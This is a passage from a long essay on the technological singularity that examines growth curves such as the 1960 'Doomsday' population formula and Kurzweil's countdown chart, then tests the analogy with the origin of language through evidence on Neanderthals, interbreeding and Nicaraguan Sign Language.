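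It also depends on whether the enhanced person is still Molly. If the cloud did 99.9% of her thinking, she might remember her life in 2004 perfectly but care about it as little as most adults care about their lives at age two. Vinge's question of whether such a mind could have any fellow-feeling for its earlier self would then apply to her, even though she had never been left behind.

### An exponential has no special date

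Suppose something doubles every two years. In ten years it doubles five times and becomes 32 times as large, so it gained 31/32 of its present size, and nearly all its growth, in the last decade. This would have been equally true in 1950, and it will be true in 2150 if the growth continues.

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", where exponential growth first becomes noticeable and soon turns explosive. On a graph with ordinary axes, the position of this apparent knee depends on where the graph ends. If you plot our quantity from 1985 to 2005, the line stays near the bottom until about 2000 and then rises steeply. If you extend the graph to 2025, the rise before 2005 shrinks to almost nothing, and the steep part comes after 2020. This happens because moving along an exponential has exactly the same effect as changing the scale of the vertical axis.

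Kurzweil accepts that, in the strict mathematical sense, there will be "no discontinuity, no rupture," and that growth rates will stay finite. He expects the change to look like a rupture only to people who have not been enhanced. A single exponential has no special dates, but a curve that joined several exponentials, each faster than the last, would have them at the joins. Hanson reads economic history as this kind of curve.

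### Doomsday on a Friday

Some curves do have a special date. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. Their formula for world population becomes infinite on that day.

In many species, crowding slows growth, because the animals compete for food. The three engineers supposed that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population is better at keeping its members alive. If N is the population, they made growth per head proportional to N raised to the power 1/k. The solution is

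N = K / (T − t)ᵏ

where t is the date and T is doomsday. They fitted this curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit had k = 0.99, K = 179 billion and T = 2026.87, give or take five and a half years. The decimal part of 2026.87 falls on 13 November, which is indeed a Friday.

Because k is so close to 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. This curve is a hyperbola. An exponential takes the same time for every doubling, but each doubling on this curve takes about half the time remaining. In 1960 the next doubling should take about 33 years, the one after that about 17, and the next about 8, so infinitely many doublings fit in before the end of 2026. The engineers wrote that people's great-great-grandchildren would not starve, because "they will be squeezed to death", and advised people to have smaller families.

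The table compares the formula with rounded modern estimates of the actual population.

| Date | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 1993 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 7 October 2026 | about 1,700 | 8.3 |

For thirty years after the paper appeared, the world's population was larger than the formula predicted. Umpleby published an article in 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, says population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. According to the estimates in the table, the formula's prediction overtook the actual population at about that time and has been higher ever since.

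The formula requires population to grow by 1.5 per cent a year in 1960, 1.9 per cent in 1975 and almost 4 per cent in 2000. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s, then declined, and fell below the required rate in the mid-1970s. By then the total population was so far above the formula's figure that it stayed above it for almost another twenty years.

This explains why writers give different dates for the break. An essay on SSC Podcast (2019) puts it at 1960, near the peak in the growth rate. *End of the world in 2026?* puts it at around 2000, by which time the gap is easy to see on a graph. It attributes the gap to the model ignoring finite resources. The model does ignore them, but growth slowed mainly because people chose to have fewer children, as the engineers had recommended.

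So a curve can fit centuries of data and give an exact date for a singularity, yet stop applying decades before that date. Even people who followed the figures closely couldn't easily tell at the time that this one had stopped. If it had held, the result would have been extreme overcrowding, which nobody would have found hard to understand.

### Counting down to 2005

Kurzweil says that his exponentials, including those whose growth rate rises, never reach infinity. However, one of his best-known charts, "Countdown to Singularity" in the 2005 book, has the same form as the doomsday curve. The chart plots major events in the history of life and technology. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The points lie close to a straight line.

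The line means that each gap is a roughly constant share of the time left until the present. Life began about four billion years ago, and the first complex cells appeared two billion years later. The personal computer appeared about 28 years before the book, and the World Wide Web followed 14 years later. In both cases the next event came after about half the remaining time. If this pattern had continued, the event after the Web would have come seven years later, the next one three and a half years after that, and infinitely many would have happened before the end of 2005.

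The journalist Kevin Drum largely agreed with Kurzweil about intelligent machines, but complained in the *Washington Monthly* that the chart in Kurzweil's book "cheats" by stopping about thirty years before the present (Drum 2005). He extended the line to the previous month and found that inventions as important as the computer should now be arriving about a week apart.

Kurzweil replied by email that one can't validly extend a graph with two logarithmic axes, and that he meant his only to show that change had accelerated in the past. He is right that the line can't extend into the future, because the time axis counts backwards from the present. But Drum had extended it only to August 2005, which was already in the past, so the reply doesn't explain why events stopped following the line.

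The choice of events probably makes change appear to accelerate, because people remember more milestones from recent times and divide recent history more finely. Kurzweil tried to deal with this by combining fifteen lists from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same acceleration. Using many lists reduces the effect of any one author's taste, but modern authors all look back from nearly the same date.

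The writer Kevin Kelly made a broader objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium. He says that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn such a chart in 1800, it would have shown a singularity arriving then. He concludes that the singularity is a "phantom" that appears whenever someone looks back along an exponential.

Kelly is right about exponentials, but his Franklin example assumes that Franklin would have added events that seemed momentous in 1800 and that Kurzweil left out. If Franklin had used only Kurzweil's events up to 1800, his line would have flattened out instead of reaching a singularity in his own time. The gaps between those events shrink towards zero as they approach 2005, so in 1800 they would still have been about a century long. Franklin might well have added other events, but that makes the example evidence about how people choose milestones and only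 weak evidence about exponential growth.

### Who does the inventing

In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) agrees with Kelly that exponential growth is smooth and that the singularity "is not a discrete event". He says the metaphor refers to the event horizon, not to infinity. He argues that smooth growth can still transform the world once it reaches a certain level. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. About ten years later, the internet grew from 10 million computers to 80 million. The two rises look identical on a logarithmic graph, but the second changed how people lived.

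Kurzweil is right that smooth growth can have sudden effects. A toddler grows smoothly, but one morning she can reach the door handle, and her parents have to rearrange the house. Her growth chart has no break on that day, and nobody could work out the height of the handle from the chart.

The best reply to Kelly and Drum is that the break comes when machines take over from people the work of designing better machines. Kurzweil doesn't use this argument in his answer to Kelly, but he had supplied it the year before, when he said that machines would gain access to their own designs and improve them in ever faster cycles, until unenhanced people could no longer follow. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, the philosopher David Chalmers similarly defines the singularity as a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. Such a definition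 doesn't require a curve with a special point.

Kurzweil's curves can't be evidence for the break. He expects the rate of progress to stay on trend through the handover, but only because machines take over when people become too slow. If so, a graph of that progress would look the same whether or not anyone had been left behind. To find out, one would have to ask the people who used to do the inventing whether they could still follow the work. Kelly doubted that people going through such a change would notice it, and gave the example of the first people who learned to talk.

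## Why is the advent of language used as the comparison?

Kelly's first talkers often appear in writing about the singularity because language seems to have given some people thoughts that others could not have. Before language, nobody could have described a law, a promise or the plot of a story, or even asked what they were missing. There were also no promises to describe, since making a promise consists largely of saying something. Language therefore added things to the world as well as giving people words for what was already there. If superhuman minds did the same, their new institutions and kinds of thought might be as far beyond our understanding as promises were for our ancestors before language.

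Language also suits the argument better than the telephone or the steam engine does. Someone could explain the internet to Mark Twain in words, but nobody can explain language that way to a person who has none. If superhuman thought used a medium as far beyond language as language is beyond grunting, we might be unable to follow an explanation of it for the same reason.

Colin Campbell (not the editor who rejected Vinge's story) makes the comparison in its strongest form in an undated essay, also called *The Singularity*. He writes that people made the same stone hand axes for about a million years, until grammar arrived some seventy thousand years ago and inventions began to appear rapidly. He calls this the previous singularity and says that it "could not be explained to the Neanderthal". To illustrate life without grammar, he describes Chaser, a border collie who learned the names of 1,022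 objects. He writes that a dog may know a thousand words but doesn't know what tomorrow is, and that "You can't show the dog a picture of tomorrow."

Campbell also claims that we can't understand what life was like before grammar. But he describes a man running into camp and calling "Dead elephant!", and everyone grabbing as many axes as they can carry and following him. The scene may be wrong, but any reader can understand it. If grammar created a barrier, it seems to have mainly kept people who lived before it from understanding life after it.

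The comparison is also much weaker when both sides have language. The economist Brad DeLong asked his twelve-year-old daughter to describe her day in a letter to ancestors from before farming, and Fabius Maximus' *Looking at technological singularities in our past & future* (2015) reprints his account. She wrote one paragraph, in which she was dancing to her iPod when a friend rode up in a minivan and asked about seeing the film *Wedding Crashers*. Then she refused to continue, saying that the singularity was in our past and the task was impossible. DeLong thought that the ancestors would understand the dancing, the friendship and the strict parents, but that a wedding crasher would be very hard to explain to someone who had always lived in a group of about forty. The explanation would take a while, but it could start with the fact that some weddings have so many guests that a stranger can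 walk in and eat.

The same post includes a sketch by Pat Mathews, set about nine thousand years ago. A shaman foresees a time when everybody can have all the meat, fat and sweet things they want, and people consider this a terrible problem. His chief understands this correct forecast but doesn't believe it, and concludes that the shaman has been eating strange mushrooms.

### Different uses of the same comparison

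Vinge's 1993 version compared humans with animals in general and didn't mention language. Animals can adapt and invent, he wrote, but often no faster than natural selection, in which the creatures with worse designs die. People can run "what-if's" in their heads, such as imagining a fall through thin ice before stepping onto it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected machines to run such simulations faster still, and concluded that this change would be as radical as the one from lower animals to humans.

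However, going from natural selection to imagination changes the method, whereas going from imagination to machines, as Vinge describes it here, mostly speeds the method up. By his own account, speed alone gives only weak superhumanity. So the comparison supports his claim about the pace of change better than his claim that people could not understand the result. To support the second claim, he would need a third method, as different from imagination as imagination is from natural selection. He acknowledged how little he had to go on when he wrote, about what would happen a month or two after the singularity, "I have only analogies to point to: The rise of humankind."

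Kelly, on The Technium, uses language for nearly the opposite purpose. He calls both language and writing singularities "of sorts", but says that people acquired language gradually and never noticed. He illustrates this with a story in which a caveman at a campfire excitedly announces that they are all using words, and the others miss his point and suspect he has been drinking.

Damien Sullivan went further in 1998, in a post that Finney and colleagues reproduce under the title "Singularity: been there, done that". He had heard that no single person can fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. So people were already producing things too big for any one mind, through firms that depend on language, money, writing and law. A chief executive has an ordinary human mind but bases her decisions on more work than any one person could do. Sullivan thought that if people linked their brains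 directly, individual life would change enormously, while large organisations would carry on much as before. He allowed that people might dissolve into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities", which would leave novelists with nothing to write about, but even then an economist might record only a modest rise in output.

No single engineer understands all of a 747, but engineers aren't cut off from it, because each part has someone who understands it and can explain it to a colleague. Vinge's strongly superhuman mind would be different if it had parts that nobody could understand.

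New Savanna's *Redefining the Coming Singularity* (2017) sets out the four ranks into which William Benzon and his late collaborator David Hays divided the history of thought.

| Rank | Medium | Kind of thinking it makes routine | Began, years ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speech | Abstraction, through metaphor | 50,000 |
| 2 | Writing | Rationalization, through defining words with words | 5,000 |
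| 3 | Calculation | Theory, through algorithms | 500 |
| 4 | Computing | Models, through control | 50 |

Benzon says that after each advance, the new thinker "can think about what the old thinker thought with". For example, a speaker uses the word "justice", and a philosopher who can write asks what it means. Benzon calls these advances singularities and claims that people before one cannot imagine the world of people after it. He says new ideas don't reduce to old ones, although they can often be crudely approximated. Science journalists provide such approximations, which let readers follow an idea without being able to use it.

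This barrier is only partial. A reader who gets a rough idea of quantum mechanics from a magazine understands some of it. Benzon also says that the older kinds of thinking never disappear. He ranks a culture by the best thinking that an influential group can do routinely, but much of the population thinks at lower ranks, so people on both sides of his singularities may live in the same community.

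Benzon's dates have the same pattern as Kurzweil's countdown chart. Each rank began ten times more recently than the last, so if the pattern continued, the fifth would have begun five years before Benzon wrote, and the sixth six months before. He doubts that it can continue, because people need time to think their way out of the system they grew up in.

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) use the advent of language to argue against the idea that a single mind will advance rapidly on its own. The three, who all work with a research team at Google, claim that each earlier "intelligence explosion" produced a new social unit of thought rather than upgrading individual brains. Language let knowledge build up over generations without anyone having to reconstruct all of it. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions plan further ahead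 than any of their members. They expect that if artificial intelligence follows the same path, the next explosion will be "plural, social, and deeply entangled with its forebears (us!)".

One of their own examples shows that being entangled with a system doesn't guarantee understanding it. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounting system did for the whole economy, though he was about as entangled with it as anyone could be. They call the system "functionally more intelligent than he was". If the next intelligence explosion resembles this one, people may work within it without understanding what it does.

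### The biologists' list

Evans and colleagues borrow the idea of a major transition from evolutionary biology. In *The major evolutionary transitions*, Szathmary and Maynard Smith (1995) pointed out that evolution has no general tendency to make living things more complex. Some lineages did become more complex, and the two biologists suggested that this happened through a few changes in how living things store and transmit information. Their list of eight such changes ends with language.

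In *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, Szathmáry (2015) shortened the list of major transitions to seven: the first simple cells, the genetic code, complex cells, plastids (which include the parts of plant cells that capture sunlight), many-celled bodies, animal societies such as bee colonies, and human societies with language. The list ends there and does not include writing or computing.

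In many major transitions, units that used to reproduce alone join into a larger unit, as single cells did when they formed bodies. A new kind of inheritance often appears too, usually limited at first. Inheritance is limited if it can pass on only a few types of thing, and unlimited if the possible types vastly outnumber the individuals that will ever exist. An animal with ten alarm calls can pass on only ten messages, while a person with a thousand words can make 1,000⁵, or a million billion, different five-word strings. Even if only one string in a thousand made sense, there would be more messages than people who have ever lived.

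Szathmáry thinks language began with *Homo erectus*, an early human species that lived in bands and had to face down predators to scavenge from carcasses. This required cooperation among people who were not close relatives, and the first words evolved along with it. As the early language grew more complex, grandmothers became important, both for passing on knowledge and for looking after grandchildren. Language eventually allowed what he calls a "negotiated division of labor", in which two unrelated people could agree on who would do what tomorrow. The border collie Chaser could not have made such an agreement, however many words she learned.

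Language fits awkwardly on the list of major transitions. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025) reports the criticism that no free-living creatures merged into a higher-level individual when people began to talk. For the same reason, *Translating Research on Evolutionary Transitions Into the Teaching of Hierarchical Complexity* (2025) counts language as a change in how information travels, not in individuality. Szathmáry partly agrees, granting that human groups don't last long enough to count in a purely biological sense.

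*Transitions in cognitive evolution* describes the theory's claim that a change in inheritance alters what can evolve afterwards. The immediate cause of a transition can be mundane. Chromosomes may have evolved because joined genes are copied together and so compete less, and they only later allowed networks of genes that separate genes could not have formed. These accounts of the theory make no claim about whether those before a transition can understand those after it, and most of the units on the list are molecules and cells, which can't understand anything.

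According to *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions*, simpler forms of life continue to exist alongside more complex ones after a transition. Szathmáry says, for example, that the Earth can still be regarded as the planet of bacteria. But particular kinds of creatures can still die out, as all our ancestors without language did.

The biology is also less reassuring about entanglement than Evans and colleagues suggest. After many transitions, units that could once reproduce alone can reproduce only as parts of the larger unit. Mitochondria, which supply energy in our cells, descend from free-living bacteria but are now so deeply entangled with our cells that they cannot survive outside them.

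Some recent work considers whether people might become parts in this way. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* examines whether humans are undergoing another major transition, and stresses the difference between new ways of passing on information and a new unit that natural selection can act on. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that even if a person and a machine became one evolutionary unit, they would need something more to become one mind. Answering either question would not settle whether the human part would understand the whole.

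*Instrumental succession* (2026) describes the merger as already under way, because language models "reason in human concepts, and communicate in human language". Whether they reason as we do is open to dispute, but they plainly use our language. This shared language weakens the comparison, since speechless people had no language in common with the first speakers. Machines might later develop a medium of their own, but that would not by itself make them forget ours, just as adults who can talk still communicate with babies by smiling and pointing.

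### The baby and the goldfish

We can't tell from the size of the gap between two minds at one moment whether it will last. A newborn baby understands as little about mortgages as a goldfish does, but only the baby could come to understand them over the next twenty years or so.

A lesser mind can cross a learnable gap with time and help, but no amount of teaching will get it across a species gap, because it lacks the necessary brain. A three-year-old, for example, may know about as many words as Chaser did and be equally hazy about tomorrow, but in a year or two she will be asking how many days are left until her birthday.

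A child learns language by living among people who talk, without anyone explaining it to her first. So even though nobody can explain language in words to someone who has none, that person may still be able to acquire it.

Campbell's essay treats the arrival of grammar as both kinds of gap. He calls the discovery of symbols an "invention" and says that a new language trick "went viral", but he also says that grammar needed brain hardware that only our own ancestors developed. An invention can spread to anyone able to learn it, while new brain hardware spreads only to descendants. If grammar was an invention, the Neanderthals just hadn't learned it yet, but if it needed new hardware, they were more like Chaser. Until we know which kind of gap language opened, we can't use the comparison to work out which kind superhuman intelligence would open.

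Vinge's goldfish is separated from humans by species, whereas a person can learn Benzon's ranks. Benzon still makes them sound almost as forbidding. He builds on the psychologist Jean Piaget, who argued that a five-year-old cannot think like a ten-year-old, however many facts she knows, because she lacks the logical forms. But she will usually acquire them within five years. Benzon adds that people must learn the ranks in order, and that he knows of nobody who has gone straight from primary school to quantum mechanics. Even so, a girl born among hunter-gatherers and brought up in Paris could master all four ranks by her mid-twenties, although humanity took fifty thousand years to develop them.

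A learnable gap can still leave people behind if there is too much to learn. Suppose each rank takes six years of study and superhuman minds add twenty more ranks. A student who had already learned the first four would need another 120 years and would die before finishing. She would be cut off in practice, but a longer life or faster learning would let her finish, while neither would help the goldfish.

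So the third step of the argument, that those who lack an ability cannot understand those who have it, holds only for a gap between species. If superhuman minds differed from us as adults differ from babies, they could teach us if they wanted to. But if the gap were like the one between us and goldfish, we couldn't understand even a willing teacher without first changing our own brains.

Some prediction is possible even between species. In a post that Finney and colleagues collect, Hal Finney pointed out that insects probably don't understand anything, so it means little to say that they don't understand us. He asked instead whether they can predict us in the few ways that matter to them. A butterfly avoids large animals, some of which are people trying to catch it, and to that extent its model of people is correct. Fleas and lice have thrived on us. Finney concluded that we might likewise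 foresee some simple things about posthumans. However, a flea's instincts fit only the kinds of danger its ancestors met, so they did not prepare it for insecticide.

### Can a change be both unnoticed and impassable?

Kelly thinks people would pass through a singularity without noticing, while Vinge thinks they would face a wall. Both can be right, because small changes can add up to a large one. Latin turned into French over roughly eighty generations. Parents and children understood each other throughout, so no one would have noticed a break, but a Roman could not have followed a conversation in modern Paris. If each generation kept 98 per cent of what it inherited, the last would have only about 20 per cent of the original, since 0.98⁸⁰ is about 0.2.

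Vinge granted that the singularity is a wall only for people who don't raise their own intelligence along the way. In Kelly's story, the cavemen all learn to talk together, so there is nobody who could be left behind.

Kelly and Vinge do disagree about speed. Kelly expected life over the next hundred years to seem ordinary while something new formed that people would recognise only slowly. Vinge was asking about the first day or two after the event. A change can go unnoticed, as Kelly described, if it is slow enough for each generation to get used to its own small part. Latin, for example, became French too slowly for any one speaker to witness the whole change. In a hard takeoff, people who remembered the old world would still be alive a few weeks later and would almost certainly notice the difference.

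Kelly's claim that a transition is clear only in retrospect is better supported. Szathmáry similarly thinks that in biology, an observer who saw independent units joining, sharing work and developing a new kind of inheritance could tell that a transition was coming, but not whether it would be major or remain a minor curiosity.

But Kelly also claims that people can perceive a new level of organisation only once they have reached it, which seems too strong. Someone who can't read can see that a letter has made her neighbour cry. A man at Kelly's campfire who had not learned to talk wouldn't know what words were, but he might well notice that the others kept getting to the food first.

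## Did language cut its first speakers off from those without it?

There may never have been a man like the one at Kelly's campfire, who couldn't talk while everyone around him could. If language arrived in a single step, somebody had it when nobody else did. If it built up over hundreds of thousands of years, each generation talked slightly better than its parents, and nobody lived among people who could do something he couldn't do at all. How language began also bears on whether people without it could have learned it or, like Vinge's goldfish, lacked the necessary brain.

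### Prometheus and his relatives

The best-known theory of a sudden origin comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick. They think the core of language is a single operation, which they call Merge. It joins two items into a unit, which it can then join to something else. "Red" and "apples" make "red apples", which can go into "eat red apples", then "bears eat red apples", then "Ann thinks bears eat red apples", and so on without limit. An operation either works on its own results or it doesn't, so in their view Merge could not have evolved in stages. Dediu and Levinson (2013) reject this theory in *On the antiquity of language*, but they quote Chomsky's account of how Merge might have begun, with "a rewiring of the brain" in one individual, whom he calls Prometheus.

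Prometheus's parents lacked Merge. So did the partner he needed to pass the mutation on. If one copy of the mutation was enough, about half his children would have inherited it, and for many generations some spouses and siblings would have differed in whether they had it. So the theory with the sharpest break still requires people with and without Merge to have lived together from the beginning.

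Chomsky supposes that Merge at first served only private thought, and that people later found a way to express it. Until then, Prometheus, the first person with Merge, would have had thoughts he couldn't tell anyone, even the children who had inherited his ability. His parents could not have learned Merge from him, because they lacked the wiring for it.

*A Gradualist Scenario for Language Evolution* points out that Chomsky used to date the emergence of language to just over 50,000 years ago, whereas he and Berwick now allow dates as early as 200,000 years ago.

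The earlier figure suited the views of the archaeologist Richard Klein. People with skeletons like ours lived in Africa for more than 100,000 years while making tools much like those of the Neanderthals in Europe and western Asia. Klein saw a burst of art, ornaments, bone tools and long-distance migration about 50,000 years ago. He thought the simplest explanation was a genetic change in the brain, perhaps one that made fully modern language possible. Skulls show no difference in brain size before and after the supposed change, so he had to infer it from the objects people left.

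In 2000, Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks disputed the evidence for the burst in an article called "The revolution that wasn't". They found that most of the supposedly new behaviour, such as making blades and bone tools, fishing, grinding pigment and carrying materials over long distances, had appeared much earlier in Africa, scattered over a wide area and tens of thousands of years. Archaeologists had seen a revolution because they had worked mostly in Europe, where all these behaviours appeared together when people who already practised them arrived.

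The case against a sudden burst of new behaviour is strong, but it doesn't show that language developed slowly. People might have acquired grammar all at once and then taken 100,000 years to invent fishing gear and beads. In small, scattered groups, useful inventions may also have died out several times before one lasted.

### A date from the family tree

Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, argue from living populations rather than from old objects, which are hard to interpret. Every human population today has full language, and any healthy baby can learn the language of any other population. If the capacity for language had appeared after our species first divided into separate populations, some populations today should lack it or have something quite different. None do, so the capacity should be older than the division.

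Geneticists use the number of differences that have built up between populations' DNA to estimate when the populations divided. The oldest division still visible separates the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa from everyone else's. Miyagawa and colleagues collected 15 estimates of its date, published between 2007 and 2023, and settled on about 135,000 years ago, give or take 20,000. The individual estimates vary much more widely than that, with lower limits from 53,000 to 178,000 years ago and upper limits from 110,000 to 210,000.

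If this is right, Klein's mutation of 50,000 years ago comes too late, and so does the grammar that Colin Campbell's essay dates to 70,000 years ago. A defender of a late mutation could reply that African populations went on exchanging genes after they divided, so a useful new gene might have spread to all of them. That is possible, but the gene would have had to reach every human population.

Miyagawa and colleagues' argument dates only the capacity for language, and gives only the latest time it could have appeared, about 135,000 years ago. According to them, engraving, ornaments and the use of pigment became routine about 100,000 years ago, and they propose that language triggered the change. The gap between the two dates is 35,000 years, or about 1,200 generations. A speaker who lived at the start of this period could not have known that a change was under way.

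They also think that the earliest people of our species already had "language-ready" brains before they had language. If so, the last people without language had the same brains as their descendants but no community that talked. One of their babies, brought up today, would learn to talk in the usual two or three years. Learning could then have closed this gap, unlike the one between Prometheus and his parents.

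### Could Neanderthals talk?

The cut-off claim is strongest for Neanderthals, since Campbell wrote that grammar could not be explained to them. Dediu and Levinson, however, think Neanderthals already had grammar. They argue that something close to modern language existed in our common ancestor with Neanderthals about half a million years ago, and that small genetic and cultural changes have accumulated since. They credit Neanderthals with modern speech, a vocabulary and some system for combining words, though perhaps with fewer sounds or simpler sentences than ours.

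Part of their evidence comes from FOXP2, the gene with the best-known link to speech. The human version makes a protein that differs from the chimpanzee's in two places, and Neanderthals share both changes. A stretch of DNA that helps control the gene differs between most living people and Neanderthals, but about 10 per cent of present-day Africans have the Neanderthal form and speak normally.

Berwick, Hauser and Tattersall (2013), in *Neanderthal language*, reply that FOXP2 is only one of many genes involved in speech and mostly concerns producing spoken words. Neanderthals lacked the human forms of some other genes that researchers have linked to language. The shape of a fossil throat doesn't show whether the brain had grammar. They conclude that no fossil, tool or gene now known could show that Neanderthals had language.

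This conclusion is fair, but if the evidence can't show that Neanderthals had language, it can hardly rule it out. More recent finds have not ended the dispute. Gabrić (2021), in *Book Review*, describes many new claims that Neanderthals wore ornaments, buried their dead and made art, and notes that archaeologists now routinely infer language from such behaviour. But these inferences are all indirect. Bowerbirds also collect coloured objects and arrange them to impress others, yet they are not thought to have grammar.

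The two sides also mean somewhat different things by "language". Dediu and Levinson mean everything people use to connect sounds with meanings, while Berwick and colleagues mean mainly the system in the mind that builds sentences. A Neanderthal might have had the first without the second. With a few hundred words and no Merge, he could have told a visitor that there was a bear in the cave, but not that his brother wrongly believed the bear had left. Their conversation would have been limited, but he could still have told her useful things.

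### Children of both populations

Modern humans and Neanderthals certainly interbred, since people whose ancestry lies mainly outside Africa have about 2 per cent Neanderthal DNA. Geneticists date the mixing by the length of the Neanderthal pieces. A child with one Neanderthal parent inherits whole Neanderthal chromosomes, and these break into shorter pieces over later generations, so longer pieces indicate a more recent Neanderthal ancestor.

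Sümer, Rougier and colleagues (2024), in *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture*, measured the pieces of Neanderthal DNA in people who lived about 45,000 years ago at Ranis in Germany and Zlatý kůň in Czechia. Their best estimate was that the mixing happened about 80 generations, or roughly 2,300 years, before these people lived. Every other non-African whose genome has been sequenced also carries DNA from this episode, which the researchers date to between 45,000 and 49,000 years ago. Iasi, Chintalapati and colleagues (2024), in *Neanderthal ancestry through time*, used 59 ancient genomes and 275 from living people, and found that most of the mixing happened between 50,500 and 43,500 years ago. The two results agree well, and the longer period, from the second study, would cover about 240 generations of occasional contact.

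Contact between modern humans and Neanderthals left uneven genetic traces. Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, report that all 13 modern humans from Eurasia whose genomes are more than 40,000 years old had Neanderthal ancestors. Four of them had one just four to ten generations back. But none of the 16 Neanderthals from roughly the last 10,000 years of their existence had a recent modern human ancestor, even though some lived when modern humans were already in the region.

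The researchers suggest several explanations. Children with one Neanderthal parent may usually have grown up among modern humans, or may have survived better there. Or the mixing may have affected only a few local groups of Neanderthals, while all later Eurasians descend from the modern humans who took part. If the first explanation is right, these children grew up among people who talked, and enough of them had children of their own for their DNA to survive.

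*Interbreeding between Neanderthals and modern humans was strongly sex biased* (2026) adds that the couples were mostly Neanderthal men and modern human women. Its evidence is a 62 per cent relative excess of modern human ancestry on Neanderthal X chromosomes. Women have two X chromosomes and men only one, so modern human women who had children with Neanderthal men would have contributed more than their share of X chromosomes. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, reports that the researchers consider mating preference the simplest explanation, though different migration patterns among men and women could also have produced the excess. The DNA does not show whose preference it was, or whether the women had any choice.

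Living people have no Neanderthal DNA in several large regions of the genome, probably because the Neanderthal versions harmed those who inherited them. Sümer and colleagues found that most of these regions lost their Neanderthal DNA within about 80 generations of the mixing. One of the regions contains FOXP2, a gene linked to speech. The Neanderthal genes there may have made it harder to talk, but the evidence is weak because the region contains many other genes that could have caused the harm, and the FOXP2 protein is the same in Neanderthals and modern humans.

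If Neanderthals could talk, these encounters were between peoples with different languages, so they are not evidence about a barrier between those with language and those without. If Neanderthals could not talk, people with language had children with people who had none and raised at least some of those children, so language did not keep the two populations entirely apart. In either case, we can't tell whether the parents understood each other, because people can have a child together without talking.

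The clear division between people with language and people without it may also be wrong. *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure* reports that relatives of early modern humans interbred with the ancestors of some Neanderthals about 200,000 years ago. If our ancestors had the genes for language by then, as Berwick and Chomsky now allow, some Neanderthals may have inherited them through this interbreeding.

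### The children who made a language

Living people make better test cases than Neanderthals, because researchers can find out who has language and what they can do with it. But unlike Neanderthals, living people all have modern human brains, so they can only show what happens when learning can close the gap.

Until the late 1970s, most deaf children in Nicaragua grew up in hearing families that knew no sign language. Each family worked out its own gestures for everyday needs, which linguists call homesign. New special schools in Managua then brought many of these children together. The teachers concentrated on spoken Spanish, but outside lessons the children signed to each other, pooled their gestures, and within a few years had the beginnings of a new language.

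*Thematic roles* explains how researchers divide users of a new sign language into cohorts. The first cohort had each other to sign with but no existing language to learn. Later cohorts learned the language from older children and added to it. Even the first cohort of Nicaraguan signers used word order to distinguish a person acting from a thing acted on, as when a girl pushed a box. They were less consistent when both were people, as when a girl pushed a boy. In Central Taurus Sign Language, which arose in Turkey at about the same time, the first generation had no consistent way of marking who did what to whom, but the second and third did.

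So the younger signers had a richer language than the people who invented it, without any change in their brains. This fits Miyagawa and colleagues' idea that human brains were ready for language before it existed. However, the Nicaraguan children grew up in a society that already used language, among adults who wanted to communicate with them. Early humans had no such help, and might have needed thousands of years to do what the children did in ten.

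### What the older signers learned later

In 2009 the psychologists Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas published a study of whether the richer language had changed what people could understand about each other. They compared first-cohort signers, who were by then adults, with second-cohort signers, who were mostly teenagers. Fewer than twenty people took part. Pyers and Senghas recorded how often each person used signs for mental states, such as thinking or knowing, and then gave them a false-belief task.

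A task of this kind tests whether someone can predict what a mistaken person will do. In a typical version, a boy puts his toy under the bed and leaves the room, and his brother moves it to a box. The person being tested is asked where the boy will look when he comes back. Most five-year-olds say under the bed, while most three-year-olds point to the box, because that is where the toy is. Pyers and Senghas told their stories in pictures and had people choose the right ending, so that no one would fail just because they didn't understand the question.

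The older signers used few signs for mental states and did badly on the false-belief task, while the younger ones did much better. The older signers had over ten more years of ordinary social experience, so that experience was evidently not enough. When Pyers and Senghas tested them again about two years later, some of the older signers had learned more signs for mental states, and their understanding of false beliefs had also improved.

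Language could help people understand false beliefs because some sentences put one claim inside another. "He thinks the toy is under the bed" can be true even when the toy is in the box. Learning to use such sentences gives people regular practice at separating what is true from what someone believes. According to *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, deaf children who learn language late also come to understand false beliefs late, and their grasp of this kind of sentence partly predicts how well they understand false beliefs.

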